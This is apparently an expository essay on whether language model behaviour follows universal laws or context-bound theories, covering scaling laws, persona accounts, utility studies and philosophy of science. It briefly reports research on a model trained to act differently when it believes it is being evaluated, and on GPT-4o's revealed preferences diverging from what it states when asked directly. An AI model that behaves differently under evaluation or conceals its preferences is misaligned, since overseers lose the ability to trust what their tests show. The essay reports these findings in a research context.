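# Can language model behaviour be described by universal laws, or only by theories tied to a context?

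## What would count as a law of language model behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible continuation is and drawing from those probabilities. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. A model's answer to a question depends on all the other text it receives. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence follows laws that hold in every setting, or whether findings about it describe only the settings where someone tested them.

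*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that shows the dependence on a small scale. They trained a language model, Llama Nemotron, on documents that described it as writing Python code with type hints (notes that declare what kind of data a variable holds) only during evaluations. After this training, the model inserted type hints when the prompt stated or suggested that it was being evaluated. The same request for a function can therefore produce annotated code in one context and plain code in another, and someone who had studied the model only during evaluations would misjudge its coding style.

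### From a context to a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all that precedes it:

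p(response | model, context) = p(r₁ | model, context) × p(r₂ | model, context, r₁) × p(r₃ | model, context, r₁, r₂) × …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, and the question stays fixed. The context is everything else the model receives: the system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation), any character the prompt assigns, the earlier conversation, the task and the exact wording. This definition treats behaviour as a distribution, and a single answer is one draw from it. Different answers may come from the same distribution, so anyone who claims that a context changed the behaviour needs many samples from each context. In practice, researchers sort responses into categories, such as refusals and helpful answers, and study the probability of a category.

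Developers build these distributions in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they produce a base model by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. Predicting well takes more than grammar. In a story that Marks and colleagues use as an example, Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate in this way.

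A base model can serve as a crude assistant without any change to its weights. Askell and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Conditioned on these samples, the model assigns a high probability to a helpful reply, because that is the likely continuation of a document that starts this way.

Post-training, the second stage, changes the weights. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it may include further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model shaped by people's ratings, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. This produces a default persona, usually called the Assistant, which the model expresses when the prompt assigns no other. The model can move away from this persona during a conversation. In one conversation between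 Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress, *The Assistant Axis* found that the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) drifted away from the Assistant as the conversation went on.

A prompt changes only the context, while post-training changes the model. The two are hard to study separately because training determines how a model responds to a given word in the prompt. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of German replies. The model still answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin. There is no reason to expect the name to have this effect on a model without that training.

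### Three kinds of theory

An invariant law holds with the same form and constants in every context and, in its strongest version, in every model. A context-variable law is also a single relation for all contexts, but it takes measured features of the context as inputs. In a context-indexed theory, researchers estimate the constants separately for each context and have no rule for deriving them in a new one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences shift between deployment contexts (the larger tasks in which a question arises) and describes those preferences as "a context-indexed family of stances".

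To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses 2% of requests as a coding tool, 10% in a general chat service and 40% as a homework helper. Changing the wording of the requests then adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in each context. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of refusal.

| Context (invented) | Refusals before | Refusals after | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of after to before | Change in log-odds |
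|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 2% | 5% | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| General chat | 10% | 23% | 13 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Homework helper | 40% | 64% | 24 | 1.6 | 1 |

Three researchers can analyse the same data and get different results. One who subtracts percentages will report that the new wording matters about seven times as much in the homework helper as in the coding tool, and may well conclude that its effect depends on the context. One who divides the percentages will find the opposite order, with the largest effect in the coding tool. One who compares log-odds will find no difference between contexts.

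Conversely, if the new wording had added five percentage points in every case, its effect would have looked like a universal law when measured in percentage points, but the changes in log-odds would have been 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The choice of scale can therefore decide whether a regularity looks universal, so a claim of universality is incomplete unless it states the scale.

There are reasons to prefer one scale over another before looking at the data, so universality is not just a matter of notation. On the log-odds scale, independent pieces of evidence add, and no sum can push a probability past 100%. If the model refuses 95% of requests in a fourth invented context, adding the average difference of the first three, about 14 points, gives an impossible 109%, while adding 1 to the log-odds gives 98%. However, it takes a lot of data to verify that an effect is constant in log-odds. With 100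 requests before the change and 100 after it, the standard error of the measured change is about 0.3 in the homework helper and above 0.8 in the coding tool, where refusals are rare. A true effect of 1 in the coding tool could easily be measured as 0 or 2, and a researcher could mistake that noise for dependence on context.

In symbols, the example has the form

log-odds of refusal = a(context) + b × (new wording),

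where the last term is 1 for the new wording and 0 for the old. The constant b is 1 everywhere, which makes the effect of the wording an invariant law within the example. The baseline a is about −3.9, −2.2 and −0.4 in the three contexts, and so far nothing connects these figures, which makes the account of the baseline context-indexed. One body of data can support both kinds of theory, about two different quantities.

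Suppose someone notices that the three system prompts contain zero, one and two warnings about misuse, and that the baselines are close to −3.9 plus 1.74 for each warning. This rule turns the indexed theory into a context-variable law, which can predict refusal rates in contexts nobody has tried. With three warnings, the refusal rate should be about 79%, or 91% with the new wording. Without the rule, we would have to measure these rates.

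A context-variable law must do more than list the constants for each context. If the name of the context counted as an input, any indexed theory would qualify, because a lookup table could replace the formula. A straight line through three points is only slightly better, since it has two free constants of its own. A rule counts as a law of this kind if it computes the constants from features that a researcher can measure before seeing how the model behaves, and if its results are correct in a held-out context, one that played no part in the fitting. Most of the disagreement between defenders of the three kinds of theory is about whether any rule passes this test. Defenders of indexed theories can accept that behaviour in each context is orderly but doubt that anyone has a rule that predicts behaviour in a new one.

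Explanations by persona face the same demand. *R$^2$A* (2026) writes behaviour as a sum over persona states, which in simplified notation reads

p(response | model, context) = ∫ q(z | context) P(response | context, z) dz.

The function q gives the probability that the model takes on persona state z in this context, and P gives the probability of the response given that state. The paper presents the formula as a functional decomposition, so the two steps need not correspond to separate parts of the network. Read that way, the formula can fit any behaviour. It rules out some behaviours only when someone states how q depends on the context. That statement would itself be a context-variable law with a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from responses because they cannot observe it directly.

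### Why the weights are not a theory

A model's own weights already pass the held-out test. Anyone who has them can run the model on any context and obtain p(response | model, context), with no fitting and no error beyond rounding. Accurate prediction therefore can't be the only requirement for a law.

But the weights don't compress the model's behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and the only general way to use them to predict what the model does in a new context is to run it there, which is the experiment a theory was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule in the invented example covers any number of contexts with three constants. An indexed theory of the same behaviour needs a new constant for every context, so it compresses the responses within each context but not across contexts.

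Exact probabilities can also leave an outcome unexplained, as an example from the philosopher of science Cartwright's *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* shows. She planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm. Camellias like rich soil but cannot stand heat at the roots, and many of hers died. She supposes that the complete facts are statistical, and that 62 per cent of camellias in exactly those circumstances die. Someone could know this figure and still not know that heat killed the plants that died while the rich soil helped the ones that thrived. Similarly, the probabilities computed from a model's weights are exact but leave open which feature of the context made the difference.

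Unlike a gardener, who cannot replant the same camellia in cool soil, anyone with the weights can delete a sentence from the prompt and run the model again. This makes the weights very useful for finding a theory. Researchers can also look inside them for mechanisms, and a description of a mechanism could be much shorter than the weights.

### Invariance, special conditions and decay

Philosophers have debated for decades how to treat sciences whose generalisations have exceptions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that invariance qualifies a generalisation to explain something, and rejects the view that every generalisation must be either a law or an accident. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under a certain range of changes, which he calls its domain of invariance. The domain can be wide or narrow, so invariance comes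 in degrees, and a generalisation can explain what happens within its domain even if it has exceptions outside it.

Woodward's test for a generalisation is whether it holds under an intervention on a variable in the relation itself, since even an accidental truth survives many changes in the background. An intervention on X is roughly a change to X that can affect Y only through X and that is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. For example, a falling barometer goes with storms, but if an experimenter fixes the needle at randomly chosen readings, the storms are unaffected. Woodward's example of an accidental truth is the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would stay true whatever the position of Mars, but it fails when someone puts a penny in the pocket, because the penny does not turn into a dime. The ideal gas law does hold under an intervention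 of this kind. If someone heats a gas at constant volume, the pressure rises as the equation predicts.

A pattern in a language model's behaviour can be a correlation without a causal link, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Suppose a log of real conversations shows that a model refuses polite requests less often. Polite users might ask for harmless things more often, in which case rewriting a harmful request politely wouldn't make the model less likely to refuse. Researchers can check by giving the model the same request with and without the polite phrasing, from the same starting state. Woodward points out that nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, which is why medicine needs control groups. Changing only one thing at a time is harder, because a polite phrase also lengthens the prompt and may alter what the text implies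 about the person asking.

Woodward (2018) later extends the account to laws of nature in *Laws*, describing them as generalisations with a certain kind of independence from background conditions. On this view, "universal" and "tied to a context" are the ends of a scale, and it is useful to know how far a finding's domain extends and whether anyone can state its limits in advance.

Cartwright expects the domains to be small. Her standard example is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters a medium to the angle at which it bends. An optics textbook she uses first states the law without qualification, then some 500 pages later limits it to media whose optical properties are the same in all directions. Most media are not like that. She thinks most scientific explanations rest on such *ceteris paribus* laws, a phrase she would translate as "other things being right".

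Combinations of causes worry her more. Salt in the water shortens the cooking time of potatoes, and high altitude lengthens it, but a cook can't work out from these generalisations what happens with salt at high altitude. She grants that this case probably has a definite answer, but laws are usually hard to find where more than one theory applies. In the invented example, a warning adds 1.74 to the log-odds and the new wording adds 1 when each is tested alone. It was true by stipulation that together they add 2.74, but for a real model this is a further claim that someone has to check.

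In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, Cartwright attributes the regularities we find to what she calls a nomological machine, a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. For example, a planet traces a perfect ellipse only if no third massive body disturbs it. A benchmark with one prompt template, one sampling temperature and no earlier conversation looks much like such a machine, and the regularities it yields may be real and still depend on that setup. *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014) reports her view that laws that are true in a laboratory do not carry over to less regulated settings.

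The discovery of Neptune gives defenders of universal laws a good reply. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers who trusted Newton's law looked for another body and found one. Cartwright takes the episode as a failure to describe the circumstances properly, and thinks a weaker claim about what masses can do would have served as well. On either reading, someone defending a law of model behaviour that fails in a new context can say that the context contained a feature nobody measured. That may be true, but Cartwright says of unknown laws in general that nobody has tested them, and that the grounds for believing in them are only as good as the reasons for adopting that way of explaining things. The astronomers could say where to look for the planet, and a defender of the law should likewise name the missing feature and make a correct prediction from it.

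A different worry, from psychology, is that generalisations may stop holding over time. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1975) reported on research into interactions between aptitude and treatment, in which a treatment's effect depends on who receives it. He concluded that "Generalizations decay", in a passage that Hogarth (1985) quotes in *Why Bother with Experiments?* Cronbach argued that a conclusion describes the situation well at one time, accounts for little of the variation later, and is eventually valid only as history. He described propositions as having a half-life, which is long for claims about atoms and short for claims about open systems such as societies. He advised researchers to describe an effect afresh in each setting and to generalise late.

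Hogarth agrees with much of this but thinks early attempts at generalisation are useful as working hypotheses. Experiments had shown that people's decisions are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the task. He did not take this as evidence against simple principles, because a simple process can produce complicated behaviour. In the invented refusal rates, for example, a single constant produces effects of 3, 13 and 24 percentage points.

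### Across contexts, across models, across versions

A claim about language models can be general across contexts but not across models, or the other way round. Suppose the new wording adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in every context for one model, and 0.3 in every context for a competitor's model. The effect is then the same in every context, but its size depends on the model. A result from a single benchmark prompt, on the other hand, may hold for thirty models without any evidence that it holds for other prompts. The neural scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to its size and its training data, are claims across models. A statement that "language models do X" usually does not specify its scope, and evidence across models does not support a claim across contexts.

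One product name can cover several versions of a model, because developers often change the weights without changing the name. A stored set of weights is nearly a closed system in Cronbach's sense. Given the same input and settings, it will produce the same distribution next year, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so a finding about it need not decay. But people use the current version, and applying results from an earlier version to it requires extrapolation. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on method in social science, calls the general problem "temporal validity" and observes that people always apply findings to future settings.

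A new version of a model may require a law of a different form, not just new constants. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic asks whether its persona-based account will remain a good one. Models first learn to simulate personas in pre-training, but post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expects that growth to continue. Models with longer and more intensive post-training might behave less like personas, in which case researchers could not repair the account by re-estimating its constants.

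## The case for laws that hold across models and contexts

The best evidence for universal laws comes from the training of neural networks, where simple equations describe models that differ in design, data and size. A more ambitious claim is that a large model, once trained, has a stable ranking of possible outcomes, and that researchers recover much the same ranking however they ask for it. This claim has far less support, but it is closer to what most people want to know about behaviour.

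### Learning mechanics

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of this process is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. Researchers choose the network's design, the data and the rule for updating the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. Gases pose the same difficulty, yet physicists can relate a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature without following any molecule.

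Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence. The first is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. If we remove the nonlinear steps from a deep network, we can calculate how it learns, and Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network learns the parts of its task one after another, starting with the strongest correlation between inputs and outputs. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, although nobody can solve their equations in the same way.

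Theorists also study networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container. In this limit, the network's internal features barely change during training if the designer shrinks the final layer's weights slowly as the width grows, but adapt to the data if the weights shrink faster. Finite networks show the same contrast, which suggests that the limit is informative about real networks.

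Other laws are simple empirical relations between measurable quantities. One relates sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights, to the learning rate η, which sets the size of the training steps. When researchers train a typical network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises and then levels off near 2/η. It settles near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and near 100 at 0.02.

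The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at each width. Theorists found a way to scale a network's settings with its width so that the best learning rate hardly changes. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

The remaining evidence is that systems with different designs often end up similar. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of different models tend to become more similar as the models improve.

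Simon and colleagues acknowledge that these successes are selective. The quantities that obey laws are mostly aggregates over many weights and many samples. Even among aggregates, they say, most follow no simple general law, or don't seem to "until plotted against the right quantity". For example, sharpness settles at a different level in each run, but the product of sharpness and learning rate settles near 2 in all of them. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) similarly shows that models of different sizes have different loss curves, but that the curves fall on top of each other when we divide both compute and loss by their values at the end of training. In some conditions, the remaining differences between models are smaller than those between repeated runs of a single model. The curves stop matching if engineers scale the training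 settings badly.

Defenders of universal laws can argue that behaviour may seem to depend on context only because researchers haven't found the right quantity to measure. In the invented example of refusal rates, the effect of the new wording looked different in each context until we measured it in log-odds. This defence is convincing only if researchers name the missing quantity and use it to make a correct prediction, as astronomers did when they predicted Neptune's position. The rule for learning rates passes this test, because engineers use it to choose settings for networks they haven't built yet.

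### Scaling laws

For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the width and depth of the network mattered little within a wide range. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put size and data into one formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla formula after a model from that paper:

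L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web text, assuming that α and β are equal. The fit gives α = β ≈ 0.353, E ≈ 1.869, A ≈ 521 and B ≈ 1,488. With these constants, anyone can calculate a model's loss before training it. The last column below expresses the loss as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token.

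| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.349 | 0.347 | 2.565 | 7.7% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.155 | 0.347 | 2.371 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.155 | 0.154 | 2.178 | 11.3% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.069 | 0.068 | 2.006 | 13.4% |

Making the model ten times larger cuts the size term by 56% but leaves the data term unchanged, so the second model is short of data. The third model needs ten times as much text to cut the data term by the same proportion. By the fourth row, most of the remaining loss is the floor, which no further growth can remove.

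The power-law form has lasted better than the constants. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computation should use most of it for a larger model, with model size growing as the 0.73 power of computation and data as the 0.27 power. In the 2022 analysis, both grew at about the 0.5 power. With ten times the computation, a developer would use a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data under the first rule, but would increase both by a factor of 3.2 under the second.

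The constants also vary with the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports two estimates of the best model size for the computing budget of Gopher, an earlier model. A formula fitted to the MassiveWeb corpus gives 40 billion weights, while a different method applied to the C4 corpus gives 73 billion. Because the method and the data both change, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but a developer who used the first figure for C4 could choose a model far from the best size.

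Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a division of labour that would rescue much of the universality. They argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that only the coefficients (A and B in the formula) depend on data and architecture. Their explanation has three parts:

- The loss falls as the cube root of training time because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which is strongly nonlinear when one token is much likelier than the rest.
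- It falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because a network stores more features than it has dimensions and they interfere with each other.
- It falls in inverse proportion to the depth, because the layers average out one another's errors.

For a network of the best shape, these combine into an exponent of 1/3 for both size and data. If the developer splits computation well between size and data, the loss above the floor falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of computation. Halving that loss takes 64 times the computation, whatever the architecture.

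Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at these values and found that the resulting curves fit three separately trained families of models well. Earlier free estimates of the data exponent for one of these families, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3, and the C4 value of 0.353 is also close to it. However, a good fit with fixed exponents doesn't rule out slightly different ones. Liu and Gore also left out models with too little training, for which they don't expect the formula to hold. They call the hypothesis plausible and say it needs more verification.

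Other researchers disagree about the exponents. Simon and colleagues write that the observed values do not appear to be simple fractions, and that no framework can yet predict them reliably from the data and the architecture. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests that many architectures may share exponents, but that the dataset determines their values, so they would change with the language or the corpus. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied diffusion models, which do not generate text one token after another, and found exponents similar to those of ordinary models. This result is compatible with both accounts. For a given amount of computation, though, the best diffusion model needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla formula prescribes, and was correspondingly smaller.

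A scaling law should also predict models larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on the data it was derived from. The formula described even the largest models well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to models trained with less compute, it predicted those trained with more compute less accurately, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, since slopes differ between regimes. In Woodward's terms, a scaling law is a generalisation with a very wide domain of invariance whose limits nobody has determined precisely.

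### Phases in learning to predict words

The loss is one number for a whole model, so it reveals little about any particular sentence. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked at single words. They took sentences from a web corpus, left out any that appeared in the models' training data, and recorded the log-probability that each model gave to a word given the words before it. Then they tried to predict these log-probabilities from three simple heuristics:

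- the frequency of the word in the training data;
- its 5-gram probability, which is roughly how often the word follows the four preceding words in the training data;
- its semantic similarity to the context, which they measured with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together.

The prediction was a weighted sum of the three, with weights estimated separately for each model at each stage of training. Michaelov and colleagues studied 1,418 model instances, counting each saved stage as one. The models included transformers (the usual design) with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and smaller models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers trained 18 of the models themselves, six of each design, on the same text in the same order.

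The weights changed in the same sequence in every model. The weight on frequency first rose sharply from near zero, so that the models were mostly predicting common words. It then fell while the weight on the 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. When the weight on frequency peaked, the three heuristics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. That share then dropped, but after the earliest steps of training it never fell below half. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 new models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even between models of different designs.

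The phases came earlier in the larger models of one transformer family and later in the larger model of another. Larger models ended up with less weight on frequency and more on the 5-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues found the order of events and the list of useful predictors to be universal, while the timing and the constants depend on the model.

Two of the three heuristics are measurements of the context, so for any one model the weighted sum is a small context-variable law. It can predict the log-probability of a word in a new sentence, and it did almost as well on sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had kept out of the fitting as on those they had used. However, the held-out sentences came from the same corpus and contained no instructions or personas. The fit was also worst for the largest transformers late in training, when they were beginning to do better than small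 models on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions reflect more complex cues by then. If so, the heuristics explain least about the abilities people want from a language model. The study also followed only pre-training, so it doesn't show what post-training changes.

### A utility for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for regularities in what finished models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They usually asked each question ten times, put the options in both orders, and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model chooses one outcome over the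 other. The study covered 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary.

To see whether the choices fit together, they used a Thurstonian model, a kind of utility model. It gives each outcome a score, its utility, and the score varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and on each occasion the language model is supposed to choose the outcome whose utility happens to be higher. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so

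P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A computer then searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Suppose also that a model chooses the kayak over a parrot 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between their means, and the parrot over $10 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. The gap between the kayak and the $10 must be 1.5, so the model should choose the kayak 93% of the time. If it chose the kayak only half the time, no set of means could fit all three results. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 constants to estimate, so the utility model rules out many patterns of choices.

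Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted preference model on comparisons they had not used for the fit, and its accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If choices were coin flips, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, but decisiveness alone would not produce this result, because a model could be certain about every pair and still have cyclic preferences.

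The utilities were also informative about other questions. An agent that maximises expected utility should value a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, at the average utility of its outcomes. Larger models came closer to this. In another test, the models answered questions in free text, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but it leaves many answers that the utilities did not predict.

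Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models, including models from different developers, became more alike as the models grew more capable. This is movement towards a law with the same constants in every model. They suspect that pre-training on overlapping data is the cause. Since they studied chat models, similar post-training could also have contributed, and the comparison does not separate the two. In either case, the similarity may not last if developers begin to train their models differently.

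### Which changes the utilities survived

The tests of whether a model keeps the same utilities across contexts covered only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, fewer models than the comparison between models. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and relabelled the options, for example as "Red" and "Blue". The mean utilities correlated strongly between all these versions. Changing the sampling temperature had almost no effect on them, with correlations above 0.99.

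They also placed the questions after long extracts from software engineering tasks, and the utilities again stayed nearly the same. This changes more than the form of the question, because it adds a lot of unrelated technical text to the model's context. But the model was still explicitly asked to choose between A and B. The test shows that irrelevant material has little effect on the answers, but it doesn't show whether the same preferences would guide the model while it was writing the software.

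A correlation between mean utilities can also miss changes in how often the model makes a given choice. If a new context doubled every gap between the means and left the variances unchanged, the correlation would be 1, but a choice the model made 84% of the time would rise to 98%. Strong correlations are therefore good evidence that the ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the same constants give the right probabilities in both contexts.

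Changing the order of the options did affect the raw answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the format did not let the model express directly. In support, they point out that GPT-4o consistently took the money when they raised it to $10,000, and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, and it made the utility model considerably more accurate across many language models. This is good evidence that the pooled preference is the right quantity to measure. However, the resulting law describes an average over two prompts, while a user who asks once will get an answer that depends on the order.

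Assigning a persona changed the utilities far more. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and compared the resulting utilities. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. This is hardly a failure, since a model should follow such an instruction. But it means that the utilities depend on the persona as well as the model, so a defender of invariant preferences has to claim that the default persona stays in place across ordinary uses.

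Mazeika and colleagues rely on that claim to draw conclusions about what a model values in general. They fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The choices may reveal values that the denial conceals, or the forced choice and the direct question may be two contexts that produce different patterns of response. The fit of the utility model does not favour the first explanation over the second.

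### Average loss and a single prompt

The main objection to this approach is that a law about average loss doesn't predict how a model will respond to a given prompt. Suppose the text used to measure the loss contains one point in a million tokens where the model either begins a refusal or doesn't, and further training lowers the probability of the token that appears there from 90% to 1%. The loss at that token rises by 4.5, but the average rises by only 0.0000045, which no one would notice. Two models can have the same loss and respond to a dangerous request in opposite ways. Developers also change much of a model's behaviour in post-training, while the scaling laws describe how well it predicts text in pre-training.

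The objection already applies to test scores, which are themselves averages. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, even though the average over many tasks follows a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found in existing data that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

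Some of the lost regularity can be recovered under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have matching capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used the losses on individual tokens to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its mean error was about 2 percentage points, 44% less than that of the usual formula based on average loss. However, the predictor is itself a neural network, so it does not provide a formula that people can read.

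Simon and colleagues answer the objection by saying that theorists should choose a level of resolution. They compare a theory of everything a network does to a map as large as the world it depicts, which would be useless. They distinguish three levels at which researchers can study deep learning. Learning mechanics is its physics, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms of trained networks, is its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and place learning mechanics furthest from psychology, with interpretability connecting the two.

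They also answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. Deep learning's practical success is recent, they say, and has given theorists much more to measure, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They accept that a first-principles theory of large language models is a long way off, and hope in the meantime for local theories of single components, such as the rule for learning rates. They also want theorists to state where a theory breaks down, as physicists do when they teach a law together with its limits.

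This is a good defence of learning mechanics, but accepting it means giving up the claim that laws of training are enough to explain behaviour. The gas law is useful because engineers care about pressure and rarely about a single molecule. People who use language models sometimes care about an aggregate, such as the share of a million conversations that end in a refusal, and sometimes about one request that must not go wrong. They therefore can't just choose the level of detail that has the simplest laws, and any law at the level Simon and colleagues call psychology needs its own evidence.

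The Thurstonian model of preferences is an attempt at such a law, and it is precise enough to be useful because it gives a probability for a particular choice. It has predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes, but in the same kind of question that supplied the data. Testing it in a new context would require a different task in which the same preferences ought to matter, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that preferences shift in such tasks.

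## The case for theories tied to a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that a language model has a "context-indexed family of stances" rather than a single set of preferences. They use the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues, but fit its means and variances separately in each context. With 50 outcomes and five contexts, they have to estimate about 500 constants, compared with about 100 for a theory with one set of preferences. The context-indexed theory is still a useful summary, because those 500 or so constants describe 6,125 choice probabilities (1,225 pairs of outcomes in each of five contexts).

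### Why one model might have several sets of preferences

The way developers train models gives some reasons to expect their behaviour to depend on context. A base model learns to predict text by people with very different values. Reddit's users, for example, are far from representative of the population. To predict well, the model has to learn what people tend to say in each kind of document, and nothing in pre-training forces the values it expresses in a Reddit thread to agree with those it expresses in a news report.

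Post-training could impose one set of values on a model. Trhlik and colleagues doubt that it does, citing research from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that it mainly changes a model's style and the first few tokens of its responses. Developers have expanded post-training a great deal since then, so this argument is weaker for current models. But the most capable model that Trhlik and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reacted most to context, so more post-training has not obviously removed this sensitivity.

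Supporters of theories tied to a context also point out that different contexts activate different features (roughly, patterns of activation that correspond to concepts) inside a model. This is true, but paraphrasing a prompt changes the activations too, so we can't infer from a change in activations how much the model's choices will change.

Their most interesting reason is that a bare question, the kind researchers usually ask, is itself a context. The model still has to work out what kind of text it is continuing, and a bare question suggests one kind rather than another. When Trhlik and colleagues let models reason before answering, the reasoning after a bare question was formal, like a school essay, and more hedged than in any other context. This suggests that the answer to a bare question measures a model's preferences in one particular context, and is no better than answers in other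 contexts as evidence of the preferences behind them all.

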